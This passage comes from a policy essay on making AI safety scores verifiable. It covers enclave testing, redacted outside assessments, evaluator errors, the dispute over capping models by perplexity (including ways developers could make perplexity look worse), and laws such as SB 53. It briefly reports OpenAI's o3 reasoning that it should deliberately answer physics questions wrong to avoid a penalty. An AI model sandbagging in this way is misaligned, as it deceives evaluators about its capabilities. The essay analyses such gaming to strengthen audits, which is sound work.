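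Even a 48-fold increase in cost is affordable for a model of this size. A test that produced 500,000 tokens would cost $29 instead of 60 cents, though it would take three days instead of 41 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about fivefold with GPUs that support enclaves.

Model size is a harder limit than price. They had to compress even this small model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. The certified score would therefore be for a slightly different model from the one a customer might expect. The largest models need several GPUs, which the GPU enclaves they considered could not combine.

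The hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, also becomes a trusted party. An auditor can repeat the run on chips from several makers, so that a false result would require breaking all of them. But then a flaw in any one chip could leak the weights or the test.

Two gaps matter more for safety scores. First, Schnabl and colleagues leave denial-of-service attacks out of their threat model, so someone who controls the machine could shut it down when a run was going badly. Logging each run before it starts would expose this. Second, only the aggregate result leaves the enclave, so nobody reads the answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong to avoid a penalty for doing too well, and an enclave would certify that score as genuine. An auditor could have the enclave search the transcripts for such reasoning, or release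 a random sample to someone both sides trust.

### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator may see everything and still be unable to report it. In the fall of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the terms given in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

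METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible reason, and the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Still, readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would especially want to see it.

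The right to disclose a redaction is worth having because a report with its worst findings removed would otherwise look complete. For safety scores, evaluators could also ask for a contract that bars the developer from redacting the test version and the number of cases, runs and failures. These details reveal very little about how to build a model, and the developer could still protect its methods.

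Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give embedded evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Using several organizations helps because a company that dislikes one evaluator's findings can't easily replace them all. Even a government institute may depend on developers' cooperation, as the UK's AI Security Institute has, because it was founded without a legal right to demand a model. In other cases an outsider runs the tests but the developer publishes the results, as with Gray Swan's attacks on OpenAI's models.

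MLCommons is also less independent of AI developers than a body they neither fund nor help to run. It let companies that sponsored AILuminate choose to have their systems included in the first results. Its board has seats for large companies, and staff of Google and Meta, whose models it grades, helped write the paper. There's no evidence that this affected any grade, and developers might not take part in a test that none of them supported.

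Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Besides HAL's ungraded episodes, Kirgis and colleagues list two errors that led to underestimates. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict answer check on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5. On a test that is supposed to warn of dangerous skills, an underestimate is risky because it makes the model look further from the threshold than it is. Outside evaluators should therefore log their runs and corrections under the same rules as developers.

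### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

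Before each token of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability of each actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity.

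Developers want their models to look better on a safety score, but a developer whose model is near a limit on predictive capability wants it to look worse at prediction than it is, and can do this in several ways.

Changing the unit of measurement can make a model look better or worse without changing its predictions. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. The first model splits the passage into 250 tokens, for a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of 7.4. The second splits it into 200 longer tokens, for a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of 12.2. The second model looks much weaker only because its tokens are longer. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), a study of how loss on one dataset relates to loss on another, avoids this problem by dividing the loss by the number of bytes, which would give both models here the same figure of 0.5.

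This may already affect OpenAI's published curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a new way of splitting text that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts a broader suggestion that the curve's shape is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI says the held-out test data is small.

A developer could also sabotage a model's predictions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. A single Z in the test then makes its perplexity infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

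Anyone would notice that, but a milder version would also work. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives about 0.876 for the much stronger GPT-4.5. If these are natural logarithms per token, a developer could train GPT-4.5 to assign the correct token a probability of one in a billion at one position in every hundred. That would raise its loss by about 0.2, to roughly 1.07, and make it look weaker than GPT-3.5.

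Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to oaoage, the drawbacks Kaplan saw are that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant; that developers can change the figure through the training set-up or evaluation format; and that a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

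The first drawback is visible in figures that oaoage reproduces from Kaplan's article, where a higher index means a more capable model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models but only the third-best index. Outside control would not fix this mismatch, because even a perfectly accurate loss measurement could miss most of what made o3 stronger than GPT-4o.

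The second drawback is one that outsiders could reduce. At present, each company measures itself. OpenAI uses a set of its own internal source code, as KIberblick reports, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the two companies' figures come from different data and different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A shared limit would require an outsider to fix at least these parts:

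| Part | How a developer could look weaker | What the outsider would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Test on material unlike its training data | A shared, secret set of recent text |
| Unit | Use longer tokens | Loss per byte |
| Format | Show the model less text before each prediction | The length and layout of the preceding text |
| Model | Submit an earlier or weakened version | A hash of the base model behind the product |
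| Training | Suppress the probability of certain tokens | Inspection of the training code and data, and a short retraining to bring out hidden ability |

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared set of text fairly easily. The unit and the format need only a written rule. If the model fits in an enclave, the measurement would be well suited to running there, because the weights and the text are both secret and the result is a single number. The text would also need to be replaced regularly, before it ends up in training data, with overlap runs on the old and new text.

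Training is much harder to police. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer might have good technical reasons to switch to a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, and that it may be unclear whether this counts as gaming. Someone would have to rule on such cases, and they note that Pachocki's post does not specify who. They still support the proposal because they expect auditors to notice the worst abuses, think developers could improve the standard later, and regard perplexity as one part of a wider set of limits. Their reasoning seems adequate for a first limit, but it would be a poor basis for relying on perplexity alone.

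### Who approves a correction

Under a monotone rule, a developer needs an outsider's approval for any correction that improves its result. The outsider needs to do more than check whether each proposed change is right.

Suppose a grader flags 60 violations in 1,000 answers, but 20 of them are false alarms. It also misses 20 real violations among the 940 answers it passes. The two kinds of error cancel, so the published rate of 6% is correct. The developer then reads the 60 failures and asks for the 20 false alarms to be removed. The outsider examines all 20, agrees with every one, and approves a new rate of 4%. Each correction was right, but the new rate is two points too low because the 20 missed violations are still uncounted.

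As with Google's review of flagged answers, the remedy is to sample the passes as well. A random sample of 200 of the 940 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one missed violation, and would include about four on average. That would be enough to justify re-grading the whole set. The approver should also judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them or which verdict the developer wants.

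For a test like AILuminate, the organization that keeps the hidden prompts is the natural one to approve corrections, because only it can read the prompts. But it has its own interests, since each correction means admitting a fault in its test. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons may update its published results live when problems arise. When it does, readers need the old grade and the reason for the change as much as they do when a developer edits a system card.

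For a developer's private test, the approver would have to be an auditor or a public institute with access to the prompts and answers. An auditor will find it hard to refuse a request if the developer can dismiss them for it. Fixed terms would help, as would a public count of the requests each auditor has granted and refused. The less favorable result should stand until the approver decides, so that the developer gains nothing by delay.

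Approval also can't replace publication. Oversight committees approved the PACE trial's new scoring, but that didn't prevent years of dispute.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can redact sensitive material but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

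The 30-day rule covers the silent edits to safety frameworks that Zhu counted, but not edits to the tests behind a system card. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so it mostly doesn't cover scores for self-harm or hate speech.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter has stronger rules on records. Developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. If they update a report, they include a change log with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why the report changed. They also keep their safety documentation for at least ten years. These records are mainly for the regulator, since the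 code asks developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

Neither SB 53 nor the code generally requires a developer to publish comparable scores when it changes a test. The code comes closest when it lets a developer do less work on a new model by showing that the model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model. Part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks. This is close to the dominance rule, but it applies only to developers who want the exemption.

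The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is less settled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the companies agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that discussing perplexity could help. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. If the standards required developers to report an old model's score whenever they revise a safety test, the auditors could check it starting with the first system card they review.
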